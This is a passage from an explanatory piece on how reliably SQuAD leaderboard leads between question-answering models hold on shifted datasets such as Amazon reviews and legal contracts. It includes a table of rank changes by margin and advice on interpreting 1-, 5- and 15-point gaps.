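Awadalla and colleagues found a milder version of this in their survey of 350 models. The best fine-tuned model beat the best in-context model on SQuAD but had no lead on the other datasets.

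One remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same examples before comparing them, much as Liu and colleagues did with their 20 approaches. This removes the advantage of models that had already been trained on similar examples. But the resulting order applies to the fine-tuned models, so someone who intends only to prompt a model needs scores from prompting.

### What a lead of 1, 5 or 15 points is worth

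The counts below show how often a model that led another on SQuAD by a given margin also led on the Amazon data, one of the larger natural shifts. They use the same published scores as the tau values above, rounded to a tenth of a point.

| Lead on SQuAD, F1 | Pairs of models | Changed order on Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 591 | 216 (37%) |
| More than 1, less than 4 | 1,562 | 157 (10%) |
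| 4 to 6 | 990 | 15 (1.5%) |
| More than 6 | 3,073 | 10 (0.3%) |

The pairs are not independent, because one unusual model affects many of them. All ten changes in the last row involve RQA+IDR, a weak model that lost far fewer points than others with similar scores. Some entries are also versions of the same system. The percentages could be rather different for another collection of models.

A lead of 1 point is therefore a weak reason to prefer a model for a new source. More than a third of such leads disappeared on Amazon, compared with the half expected by chance. When two models are this close, price, speed or a small test on the new source is a better basis for choosing. With about 10,000 Amazon questions, the margin of error for XLNet-123 was ±0.6 points, so with 200 questions it would be about ±4. A test of 200 questions can therefore detect a failure like XLNet's on the New York Times,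 but it is too small to separate two models that differ by a point.

A lead of 5 points usually holds if both models had the same kind of training and the new questions resemble the old ones. It's less likely to hold on a single unusual dataset. BERT base's 9-point lead over FusionNet, for example, disappeared on DROP. If one model is fine-tuned and the other is prompted, a 5-point gap on the benchmark used for fine-tuning is very weak evidence of which will do better elsewhere.

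No model with a lead of more than 10.1 points lost it on any of the four SQuADShifts sets, so 15 points is a safe margin for newspapers, forum posts and reviews with SQuAD-style questions. A margin of about that size is not safe when the form of the answers changes. RoBERTa led BiDAF by 14 points but scored below it on legal contracts and technical support. Reading a few dozen questions and reference answers from the new source would reveal such a difference before anyone relied on the leaderboard.
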